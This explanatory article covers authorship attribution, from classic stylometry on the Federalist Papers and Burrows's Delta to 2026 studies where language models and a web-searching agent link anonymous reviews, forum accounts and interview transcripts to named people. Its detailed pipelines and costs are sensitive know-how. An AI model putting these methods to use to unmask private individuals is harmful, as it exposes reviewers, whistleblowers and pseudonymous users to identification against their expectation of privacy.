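# Identifying anonymous writers and programmers with large language models

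## How can a text or a program reveal who wrote it?

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding who wrote a text or computer program from the text or program itself. It relies on stylometry, the measurement of writing style, or on code stylometry, the equivalent for programs. Literary scholars use these methods on unsigned or disputed works, and forensic linguists use them on questioned wills and threatening letters. The same methods can be used for deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person or to another account. This matters to peer reviewers, whistleblowers, and people who post or contribute code to public software projects under a username.

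Identifying anonymous writers was long a job for specialists, who needed a short list of suspects and many writing samples from each. In 2026, researchers showed that the strongest large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often name the writer of a single unsigned text without a list or samples. The older methods are still the best place to start because anyone can check them by hand.

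### Style as a pile of small habits

The field's working premise, as stated in the series preface to Nini's *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, is that every individual has a unique way of speaking and writing. No single habit has to be unique for this to be true. Many people write "whilst", leave out the comma before "and", or begin sentences with "But", but a particular combination of many such habits is rare. Suppose there are twenty habits, half of all writers share each one, and knowing one habit tells you nothing about the others. Then only about one writer in a million has any particular combination of them. Real habits tend to occur together (someone who writes "whilst" probably also writes "colour"), so combinations are less rare than this, but many weak clues can still add up to a strong one.

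The best-studied clues in prose are function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "by" and "upon". People use them constantly, on any subject, and mostly without noticing. Laramée (2018) points out in a tutorial for historians that this makes them hard to fake. It also makes obfuscation difficult, which is rewriting a text or program to hide its author's style while keeping its meaning or function. *Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution* compared several sets of features and found that the most frequent words separated authors best.

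Character sequences are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks, often three or four characters long. They capture spelling, word endings and punctuation together, including habits that no analyst thought to look for. Punctuation is informative by itself, since people differ in how they use semicolons and dashes. Syntax includes the order of parts of speech and the way clauses nest. Programmers also differ in how they name variables and lay out code.

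The content of a text can also help identify its author, through its topic, biographical details, and citations of the author's own work. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models 1,559 published peer reviews from 47 journals and asked who had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers and for 17% of the rest. Self-citation may not explain the whole gap, because reviewers with a lot of work to cite tend to be better known.

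The same researchers tested how well topic alone identifies a paper's authors. They took 34 new papers on language technology and asked an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, to name two researchers working on each paper's problem. The model named a real co-author for 12% of the papers when given five topic keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, the figure rose to 76%. The full text therefore helps considerably, but it provides more content as well as more style, and the experiment can't separate the two.

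Whether to use clues from content as well as style depends on the task. A scholar comparing a political essay with a private letter should rely on style alone, because a shared subject makes different authors look alike. Someone trying to identify an anonymous reviewer can use any clue. Language models use both kinds. For one review in the journal *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 named the right person and listed its reasons: the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist's view of a debate about income and happiness, British spelling, and slightly non-native syntax. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but this mixture of content and style is plausible.

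### The Federalist Papers

The classic case concerns a set of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name "Publius", urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written the same twelve. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a book on the dispute in 1964. Their summary from the year before, *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), begins with how similar the two men's writing is. Both averaged about 34.6 words a sentence, so sentence length could not distinguish them.

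Hamilton and Madison used some words at very different rates. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. But some words that vary a great deal can be misleading. The rate of "war" depends on whether an essay is about armies or elections, whoever wrote it. Mosteller and Wallace therefore discarded words that depend on topic and cut their list from 165 candidates to a final 30.

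For each word, Mosteller and Wallace calculated how much more likely its count in a disputed Federalist paper would be if Madison had written the paper than if Hamilton had. For example, "also" appears 26 times in 94,000 words of Hamilton and 80 times in 114,000 words of Madison. As a precaution, they moved the two rates closer together. Under the simpler of their two probability models, four uses in a 2,000-word paper are then about ten times as likely from Madison as from Hamilton. Multiplying these ratios for all 30 words gives the overall odds, which favored Madison by 80 to 1 for No. 55, 800 to 1 for No. 56, and more for the other ten papers.

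They did not fully trust the larger numbers. Their model assumed that one man or the other wrote each paper in his usual way, and it did not account for what they called "outrageous events", such as Madison heavily rewriting a Hamilton draft. Laramée notes that some later work suggests the two men wrote more of the essays together than anyone had thought. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to a reissue of the book, credits the method with two principles that most later studies adopted: look for evidence among very common words, and add up the evidence from many words that are individually weak.

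### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace had two suspects and a heavy load of calculation. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a much simpler measure, called Delta, that can rank any number of candidates. It works like this. Pick the most frequent words in the whole collection of texts. For each word, find its rate in the unsigned text and in each candidate's known writing. Then turn every rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for the collection (the standard deviation measures how much a rate typically varies):

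z = (rate − average rate) / standard deviation

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the unsigned text and those of the candidate across the chosen words. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. Stein and Argamon pointed out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the average cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, so each word's term is the absolute difference between its rates in the two texts, divided by the standard deviation.

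This example uses three function words. The rates for Hamilton and Madison are averages per thousand words, calculated from Mosteller and Wallace's counts for 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison. The standard deviations are for all 98 papers together. The unsigned text is invented.

| Word | Hamilton | Madison | Standard deviation | Unsigned text | Gap to Hamilton | Gap to Madison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
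| by | 7.3 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 11 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| from | 5.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| to | 40.7 | 35.0 | 6.7 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| **Delta (mean gap)** | | | | | **0.50** | **0.37** |

The method attributes the unsigned text to Madison, although two of the three words are closer to Hamilton's usage. The text is 3.7 uses of "by" away from Hamilton and 4 uses of "to" away from Madison, but the gap in "to" means less because that rate varies nearly twice as much from paper to paper. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the few most common words from dominating the result.

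Three words are far too few for real work. Laramée used 30 to test Federalist No. 64, which historians attribute to Jay because a draft turned up among his papers. Delta correctly picked Jay, with a score of 1.535 against 1.609 for Madison and 1.768 for Hamilton. But the twelve disputed papers, which Laramée had entered as if they were a separate candidate, scored 1.537, almost the same as Jay. Delta ranks the candidates but doesn't show whether even the best one is a good fit.

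Scholars still use Delta. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) treats it as one of two standard methods, but first removes pronouns from the word list, along with words that appear in too few of the texts. Mosteller and Wallace had already warned about pronouns, because a first-person story will be full of "I" whoever wrote it. Other variants keep the z-scores but combine the gaps between them differently. Euclidean Delta, for example, gives large gaps extra weight, as *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) explains.

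### Who is in the running

The Federalist problem was a closed-set problem, meaning that the pool of candidate authors was known to include the real one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, observe that attribution research has usually been closed-set too, often with only tens of candidates. In open-world attribution there is no list of candidates, and the author could be anyone. In intermediate cases there is a list, but the author may not be on it. A careful method then needs a threshold below which it answers "unknown", since Delta on its own always picks a candidate.

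Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two samples have the same author. One approach, the impostor method, compares the two texts with each other and with texts by people who certainly wrote neither. If the two resemble each other more than they resemble the impostors' texts, that is evidence of a common author.

Attribution gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, partly because more people in it are likely to resemble the writer. If one person in a thousand would fit a writer's profile equally well, a pool of 20 candidates probably contains no other person who fits, while a pool of 100,000 contains about a hundred. A blind guess is also less likely to be right. Zhang and Zhang worked with anonymous reviews from a large AI conference, where, for any given review, five others picked at random would include one by the same reviewer about 0.03% of the time.

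Shrinking the pool of candidates helps for the same reason. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a sample of 2,000 confidential reviews from ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When they added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt and told the model to choose from it, accuracy rose to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

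Many studies report precision and recall instead of a single accuracy figure, which doesn't distinguish a wrong name from no name. Precision is the share of names given that are right. Recall is the share of posts by people in the candidate pool that are matched to the right person. Suppose a system is given 100 anonymous posts, 80 of them by people in the pool. If it names an author for 50 posts and gets 40 right, its precision is 80% (40 out of 50) and its recall is 50% (40 out of 80). If it names an author only for the 20 posts it is surest of and gets 19 right, precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 24%. Precision matters most for an accused person, and it falls as the share of posts by people outside the pool grows.

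### Samples on the desk, or memory

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To train it, a company runs it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. Large models have many billions of weights. These hold everything the model has kept from training, and chatting with it does not change them.

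The context window is the amount of text the model can read at once, counted in tokens. It has to hold the user's question, any documents the user supplies, and any web search results. In an open-book exam, the weights would be what the student remembers and the context window would be the papers on the desk.

A model can attribute a text in two ways. One is matching against samples, which means comparing the anonymous text with writing by known people that the user supplies or a search finds. Delta does this with arithmetic, while Zhang and Zhang use a language model. Their system puts one anonymous review and a group of ten others into the context window, has the model pick the two most likely to share its author, and sends those two on to another round. The other reviews are anonymous too, so a match links two reviews but doesn't identify the author until one of them has a name attached.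 Matching can work even if the model has no prior information about the writer, but someone has to find the samples.

In recognition from memory, a model identifies a writer using only what it learned in training, without writing samples, a list of candidates or web access. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving models one text and a short prompt. ICML's organisers had never made the 2020 reviews or their authors' names public, so a model could not simply have memorised who wrote which review. It had to connect the review with what it had learned about that person from other writing, such as their papers. The list of 3,672 names made the task close to a closed-set one, but it was still recognition from memory because the list contained no examples of anyone's writing.

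A writer can be identified by comparing a text with known samples or by using what a model learned in training, and the two routes expose different people. A model is unlikely to have learned anything useful about someone who has published almost nothing, but anyone who has a single long email from that person may be able to match it to their anonymous writing. A prolific blogger who deletes everything removes the samples from the web, but this does not change a model that has already trained on them.

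## How well can anonymous writing be matched to writing by a known author?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated that, before 2012, stylometry could tell apart about 300 authors. One group had tried 10,000, but got good results only when its program could decline to answer. In 2012, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues ran a test with 100,000 authors in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*.

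In one study, researchers took three posts from a blog and had a program search for the rest of that blog among 100,000 others. Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* reports that they had an average of 20 posts per person. The program's first choice was correct about 20% of the time, and the correct blog was in its top 20 about 35% of the time. A random guess would be correct once in 100,000 tries.

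The method again combined many weak clues. Narayanan's example, in the 2012 blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, is how often a person writes "since" rather than "because". Three blog posts are a short sample for measuring many such habits, and the program failed four times out of five.

When the program answered only if one blog stood out, its precision rose from 20% to over 80%, but it gave half as many correct answers. Out of 100,000 authors, it would name 10,000 correctly and, at 80% precision, about 2,500 incorrectly.

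The test was easier than real life because posts on one blog have the same readers and often the same tone, while a leaked memo and its author's holiday blog share neither. It was also a closed-set test, meaning that the candidates always included the rest of the blog.

Few researchers worked at that scale in the following years. The main advance was in neural networks that turn a piece of writing into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pieces get similar lists. Some researchers trained these networks on hundreds of millions of forum comments, so that comments by the same person would get similar embeddings. Embeddings are good for searching huge collections because a computer can compare two of them almost instantly. They are less good at picking the right answer from the handful of closest matches, and language models have helped most with that step.

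### Samples in the prompt

A general-purpose language model can match texts without anyone choosing a list of words or training a program on each candidate. The user puts the anonymous text into a prompt, along with writing samples from several candidates, and asks which candidate wrote it. The model can use spelling, subject, tone, or a story that appears in both the anonymous text and a candidate's sample.

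The context window limits how many samples the model can read at once. English takes roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 500-word sample is about 670 tokens. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2025, has a window of two million tokens:

2,000,000 ÷ 670 ≈ 3,000 samples

A context window of two million tokens would hold a little less than 3,000 writing samples of 500 words each, after allowing for the question and the answer. A window of one million tokens would hold about 1,500. One sample from each of Narayanan's 100,000 bloggers would come to 67 million tokens, or about 34 of the larger windows.

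Accuracy is likely to drop well before the model's context window is full. Zhang and Zhang, who used groups of ten in their peer-review experiment, also tested smaller groups of bloggers with an old open model, Qwen1.5-72B. When the pool held posts by two bloggers, the system ranked a post by the right one first 95% of the time. With five bloggers, this fell to 75%. Researchers therefore usually split the problem into small comparisons instead of filling the window with samples, or they first rule out most of the candidates with a method that needs less computation.

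### A tournament of texts

Zhang and Zhang's system, De-Anonymization at Scale, does both. Its core is a knockout tournament. With 10,000 candidate texts in groups of ten, one tournament would run like this:

1. The program shuffles the candidates and deals them into 1,000 groups. The model picks the two likeliest matches from each group, which takes 1,000 calls and leaves 2,000 texts.
2. The program deals the survivors into 200 new groups, and the model picks two from each, leaving 400.
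3. Another 40 calls leave 80 texts, and 8 more leave 16.
4. The tournament stops, because no more than 20 texts remain.

The total is 1,000 + 200 + 40 + 8 = 1,248 calls. Keeping only one text from each group would take 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 calls, but keeping two lets the right text advance even if it comes second to a strong rival. The model reads about 12,500 candidate texts in all, more than if it read each one once. In exchange, it compares only ten texts at a time, and the later comparisons are between texts that have already beaten others.

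In each group, the model's first choice earns two points and its second choice earns one, and points are worth five times as much in each new round. A text that comes first in each of the first three rounds earns 2 + 10 + 50 = 62 points. The system repeats the tournament five times with new random groups and adds up the points, so a text that is eliminated early once through bad luck can still finish near the top.

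In their experiments, Zhang and Zhang first used embeddings to cut the pool to 2,000 texts. Each tournament then took 248 model calls, so five took 1,240. They put the cost at about $1 per tournament. If the right text isn't among the 2,000, the tournament can't find it.

The most realistic test used 147,367 anonymous reviews from ICLR, a large AI conference, for the years 2023 to 2025. The reviewers' names aren't public, so the researchers couldn't check the matches themselves. Nine ICLR reviewers submitted a total of 25 of their own reviews. For each one, the system returned 20 reviews, and the reviewer reported how many of those were also theirs. The top five included at least one of the reviewer's own in 7 of the 25 cases (28%), and the full 20 did in 11 cases (44%).

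This is far above chance, since 20 random picks would succeed about 0.13% of the time. But with only 25 cases, the true success rate for the list of 20 could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The nine volunteers may also not be typical reviewers. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was cheap and is now old.

Results on standard collections were higher:

| Collection | Right author in top 5 | Right author in top 20 |
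|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews | 28% | 44% |
| Blog posts (1,500 bloggers) | 74% | 94% |
| Emails from Enron, the failed energy company (174 people) | 74% | 88% |
| Machine-learning papers (1,500 authors) | 66% | 92% |

These rows differ in difficulty. Each blogger had ten posts in the collection, so there were nine others to find. Each Enron employee had 50 emails, and 20 random picks would include one by the right person about 11% of the time. Papers usually have several authors, and a result counted if the target author's name appeared anywhere in the author list. A reviewer typically writes only a few reviews for a conference each year, so there are far fewer matches to find. Still, finding another post by the same blogger among 15,000 is impressive because the posts averaged only 116 words.

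When Zhang and Zhang dropped the knockout structure and had the model judge every group only once, top-five accuracy for blogs fell from 74% to 40%.

### Journalists and their measurements

Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang (2026) found in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* that a language model was unreliable when comparing news articles on its own. Its output tended to describe any two articles as sharply different in style, even when both were ordinary formal reporting. Their system, SALA, therefore calculates standard measurements of each article's style, such as average sentence length, the share of words that appear only once, and the number of punctuation marks. It also includes the model's own description of the tone. The model, GPT-4.1, then uses this information to judge how likely two articles are to share an author.

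In the easier of two tests, the attacker already has a particular journalist in mind and wants to know which articles that person wrote. Half of the articles in the test were by the target. The researchers scored the system with F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, on which a coin flip would get 0.5:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SALA scored 0.674 with ten known articles by the journalist, 0.801 with 200 and 0.827 with 500. Most of the gain came in the first 300 articles. Without the measurements, the model scored only 0.681 with 500 articles. Comparing embeddings did no better than chance, perhaps because the embeddings mostly captured an article's topic. The vocabulary measurements were the most useful on their own, scoring 0.728.

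Someone who has published 300 articles is exposed in this way, much more than someone who has published ten. The score also fell quickly when the attacker had to determine which of several journalists had written each article, to 0.595 for three targets and 0.363 for ten.

In the harder test, the attacker starts with an article and no suspects. When the system searched the web for likely authors, its list of 20 names included the real author for 1.2% of articles, and the complete system identified no author correctly. The researchers then gave it a database of journalists and their past work, deliberately leaving out some authors. With the database, the list of 20 included the real author for 78.1% of articles, but the system's final first choice was correct for only 7.8%, and its top three included the real author for 15.6%.

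The database mostly solved the problem of finding suspects, but choosing among them was still hard. When the real author was on the shortlist, SALA ranked that person first 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick from 20. News may be especially difficult because editors smooth out individual habits. The result also comes from GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

### Five names and an abstract

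Academic papers contain more clues to who wrote them, because researchers tend to keep writing about the same subjects. In double-blind peer review, reviewers and authors are not supposed to know each other's identities. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether a model could pick a submission's author from a reviewer's few guesses.

The researchers gave two models a paper's title and abstract and five names, one of which was a real author, usually the last one listed on the paper. They supplied no writing samples, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The papers came from 2024 and 2025, and both models' training data ended in 2023. The researchers removed papers that had an earlier version on a preprint server.

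Given five candidate authors who worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real one first for 42% of papers. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, were right 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold advantage for the model, but random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers oddly did worse than that, which makes them a poor baseline. The model did about twice as well as chance.

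When the four other names came from random fields, the model's score rose to 69%. Much of its success therefore came from matching a subject to a person known to work on it. When rivals from the same field were chosen more strictly, the other model, Llama 3-70B, scored 37%, down from 40%, so the advantage over guessing shrinks but doesn't vanish as the candidates become more alike. Gloire and Mitra also asked the models for confidence scores and counted how often the real author was among the names that together made up half of the total. This was true for 54% of the most published authors and 52% of the least published, which means prolific and junior authors were about equally exposed.

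An abstract is a few hundred words at most, and its conventions leave little room for personal style, but its subject is much harder to disguise. People who post under a username reveal even more through what they write about, because over several years they mention their job, city, hobbies and opinions about films.

### Matching what people mention

In the most extensive study of this kind so far, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues aimed to link accounts to people, or to other accounts, using everything the accounts had posted.

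They modeled their method on a 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous film ratings, released by Netflix for a competition, with public ratings on the film site IMDb. A few ratings were often enough to make a match, because few people have seen the same obscure films and rated them similarly. The Netflix data was already a table of films, scores and dates, but people used to have to turn thousands of forum posts into a table by hand.

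Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In the extract stage, a language model reads someone's posts and summarizes whatever might help to identify them. The search stage turns each summary into an embedding and finds the candidates whose summaries are most similar. In the reason stage, a language model examines this shortlist closely and picks the best match, or none if no candidate is good enough, and a stronger model may then check the choice. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence level so that the attacker can discard the weaker ones.

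#### Hacker News and LinkedIn

To be able to check the matches, the researchers used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profile from their account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The task was to match each LinkedIn profile to the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An employer trying to find what an employee had posted under a username would face the same problem.

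The search stage produced 100 candidates for each person. Grok 4.1 Fast picked one of them or gave up, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, checked the pick. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix attack. It represented each person as a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and scored two people by how much their checklists overlapped, with rare attributes counting for more than common ones. This is how many of the 987 each method found:

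| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system would correctly identify about 445 people and get four or five wrong. The older method ranks the right account first for 5.1% of people, but it can't reliably distinguish these matches from its many failures, so its recall collapses when high precision is required. Embedding search has a milder version of the same weakness. It usually puts the right account on the shortlist but can't identify it there with any certainty.

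Making the pool larger hurts surprisingly little. At 90% precision the full system found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in the pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their measurements, with N as the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Nobody has tested pools of that size, and a straight line drawn through six points between 10 and 89,000 candidates is weak evidence about 100 million.

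#### Two tests on Reddit

People who link their LinkedIn profile to their Hacker News account are unusual, so the researchers also ran tests on single Reddit accounts. They split one user's posts into two parts, treated the parts as different accounts, and tried to match them.

One test involved 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones in 2024. The system used only a list of films that a model extracted from each person's comments, with an estimated rating and date for each film. This made the task very hard, since nearly half of the users had only one film in common between the two places. The system found 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, while the older method found practically none. People who had mentioned more of the same films in both places were easier to find, with recall at 90% precision rising from 3.1%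 for those with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

The other test divided 5,000 accounts by date into halves of at least 100 comments each, with a one-year gap between them, and added 5,000 unrelated accounts to the pool as distractors. This is similar to a person abandoning an account and starting a new one, except that such a person might try to sound different. For about 80% of the users, embedding search put the matching half among the 15 closest candidates. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, then chose among those 15.

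The calibrate stage worked differently here and resembled Zhang and Zhang's tournament. A smaller model compared two proposed matches at a time and picked the more believable one. After 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, the program could sort all the matches from most to least convincing. The complete system found about a third of the users at 99% precision. The older method, which compared the forums each half had posted in, found almost nobody even at 90%. Ranking matches against each other needs a large batch of targets, so it suits someone who wants to unmask thousands of people more than someone looking for one.

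The same trick worsened results on the film data, where the stronger GPT-5.2 had already given its own confidence level for each match. This suggests that the trick helps by making up for weaker confidence estimates, and that a better model might not need it.

#### An agent with a web browser

In all of these tests, the attacker starts with a list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the open-world problem, using an agent, a language model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself. They summarised a user's posts, removed anything that would lead directly to a name, and asked the agent to find the person by searching the web.

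The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%). It named 25 others wrongly and declined to answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users, whose identities the researchers had also confirmed in advance. It correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums and gave 5 wrong names. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or project that could identify the writer.

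SALA's web search, by contrast, had found almost nobody, most likely because it had less information about each author. A news article contains very little about the reporter, but a summary of someone's Hacker News comments can include a career history, a university and the names of colleagues. The newer models probably also search better.

In one test, Lermen and colleagues tried to identify people who really were supposed to be anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic had published transcripts of an AI system's interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI in their work, with some identifying details removed. Tianshi Li had already reported identifying 6 of 24 scientists by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues selected the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and their agent named 11 of them. They judged 9 of these matches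 correct (82% precision) and rejected 2 because details in the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. They checked the matches by hand but could not be certain of them, because only the scientists and Anthropic know who was interviewed.

Nine of the original 125 people were found, or 7%, a much smaller share than in the Hacker News test. This is still worrying because the dataset was published, its participants had been promised some privacy, and each of the nine was found from a single interview.

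#### Content, and easier targets

Very little of this is stylometry. Lermen and colleagues say that their method depends mainly on what people write about, and that traditional attribution research treats such clues as a nuisance to be controlled for. In the test that split Reddit accounts by date, they instructed the model to leave traits such as a sarcastic or informal tone out of its summaries, because too many people share them, and to include lasting and distinctive facts, such as a home city or a profession. The film test used only opinions of films. Varying their punctuation would not have protected a Reddit user in either test.

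These results aren't simply an improvement on Narayanan's, because his program compared how bloggers wrote, while Lermen and colleagues' system mostly compares facts. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, which might work better than either alone, but they didn't try it.

The people in the tests were also easier to find than someone trying hard to stay anonymous. Anyone who links to a LinkedIn profile from a forum account isn't worried about being recognised, and has probably been talking freely about work for years. Removing the link and the name afterwards doesn't make the remaining posts any more guarded. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts would be. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

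The researchers answer that recall may be too high, but the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for real targets, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess more wildly. That seems reasonable, but precision would still fall if real targets were harder to find. In the LinkedIn test there were four or five wrong names for every 445 right ones. If cautious people were ten times harder to find and the number of wrong names stayed the same, there would be about 45 right ones, and precision would fall from 99% to around 90%. By the researchers' formula, it would fall further if many of the people had no account in the pool.

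The researchers also considered whether the models had memorised Reddit and Hacker News during training. They suspect that most training data includes both sites but not LinkedIn profiles. Telling GPT-5.2 to reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn test, which memory alone would not explain. Because the training data is secret, they couldn't fully separate the effects of memory and reasoning.

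### Vitalik Buterin's challenge

None of the targets in these tests were known to have disguised their writing. In June and July 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran a public challenge to find a post from 2024 in which he had disguised his writing. Someone found it with the help of an AI system.

Buterin then explained, in a message reposted on the investment platform Moomoo, that he had written the post in Chinese, translated it into English with Qwen2.5 on his own machine, and corrected the translation's mistakes by hand. This is a sensible way to remove one's usual function words and sentence rhythms, since most of the English came from the model. Running the model locally also avoided sending the draft to a company's servers.

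Buterin said the AI system's clues were his "intellectual habits" and the way he explained mathematics and algorithms, which his disguise did not hide at all because it changed only his prose. Such clues fall somewhere between style and content. The order in which someone introduces ideas, or the kind of example they use to explain an algorithm, survives translation because it is part of the argument. Removing names and places from the text would not have helped either, because these clues are not facts about the person's life.

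The search was easier than most in some ways. People knew that the post existed and that Buterin had written it, so they had to find a text by a known author rather than the author of an unknown text. Buterin has also published many technical essays for comparison. Because a public contest attracts many attempts and mainly the winning one is reported, it doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

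## Can a model name a writer from one text alone?

The people who found Buterin's disguised post could compare it with years of his essays. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, without giving it any other writing for comparison. She pasted in 125 words of an unpublished draft and asked it to guess the author. Claude answered that the author was most likely Piper.

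Piper, who tries this on each major new model, described the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The draft was the 125-word opening of a column on foreign political television, particularly *Servant of the People*, the Ukrainian comedy in which Volodymyr Zelensky played a president before he was elected to the office. Few people write columns of that kind, which narrows the field, but ChatGPT and Gemini were given the same text and guessed two other popular essayists, Matthew Yglesias and Scott Alexander.

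Piper also had to make sure that the chat program wasn't passing her identity to the model. She had memory turned off, kept no information about herself in the account and used incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and so did Piper when she sent the text through the API, which lets programmers use a model without the chat app. Account settings can change the model's guesses. One reader who repeated the test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that most of Claude's guesses came from a list of writers in the reader's own settings. After the reader removed the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

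The other texts were further from her usual work:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column on television | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School report on a student's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | Piper | K.J. Parker | no guess reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | no guess reported |

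The model needed about 500 words of the novel, instead of 125, to identify Piper. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude, Opus 4.6, had insisted that Elizabeth Sandifer wrote the film review. The application essay is the strangest result, because Piper wrote it as a teenager and now finds the prose embarrassing. But it is about competitive debating, which she has since written about, and she concedes that the subject may have revealed who she was.

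One reader suggested a subtler leak. If Piper's earlier tests were in Claude's training data, the model might have learned that a person who pastes in a passage and asks who wrote it is often Kelsey Piper. Her own tests can't rule that out, since she wrote nearly all the texts.

The exceptions were passages by friends who publish little under their own names, none of whom Claude could identify. When given something one friend had said in a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, including Piper. It also mistook another friend for someone else in the group of friends. Piper thinks people pick up habits of phrasing from those around them, so a model can identify someone's social circle without identifying the person.

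### Less famous writers

Megan McArdle, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, tried shorter and shorter passages of her writing to see how few words Opus 4.7 needed to identify her. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the results. The model needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years before, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, with the most specific biographical details removed. Piper's fiction was also harder to identify than her essays, probably because both women have published many columns and no novels.

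McArdle and Piper are among the easiest people to recognise because they have written for large audiences for years. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its own writer Tom Chivers also got a model to identify him, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which may well have been in the model's training data.

Patrick Stevens describes a better test in *Claude knows who you are*. Stevens calls himself "one of the most minor Internet personalities" to have published anything, and Claude claimed not to know who he was. He gave Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs on how to do a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he thinks he had mentioned online in perhaps three passing comments. The model reliably named him.

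His prompt was leading because it told Claude that it had identified the same author several times before, which implies that the author has published enough to be recognisable and enjoys experimenting on chatbots. Stevens also wrote the prompt in his own prose, which gave the model a larger sample of his style than the two jiu-jitsu paragraphs. But the prompt alone never produced his name, so the paragraphs did contribute something.

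For other people, models gave the wrong name or none. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* ("truesight" is slang for recognizing a writer from their text), the researcher Olli Järviniemi gave the model the same short remark in Finnish 30 times. It named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes about AI, in 23 of the runs.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, the blogger Justis Mills thinks this is what usually happens. Mills has written online under the same name for more than ten years, yet Claude could not name Mills even from a complete published post that accidentally included the blog's title. On this view, the model has learned the styles of a few well-known writers in each niche and attributes every text to the one whose style is closest. That would explain why it identifies Piper correctly, since she is the best-known writer in her style, and why it also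 names her when given her friends' writing. Stevens's result is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because nobody would consider him the leading writer in any niche, but the Finnish remark fits it well.

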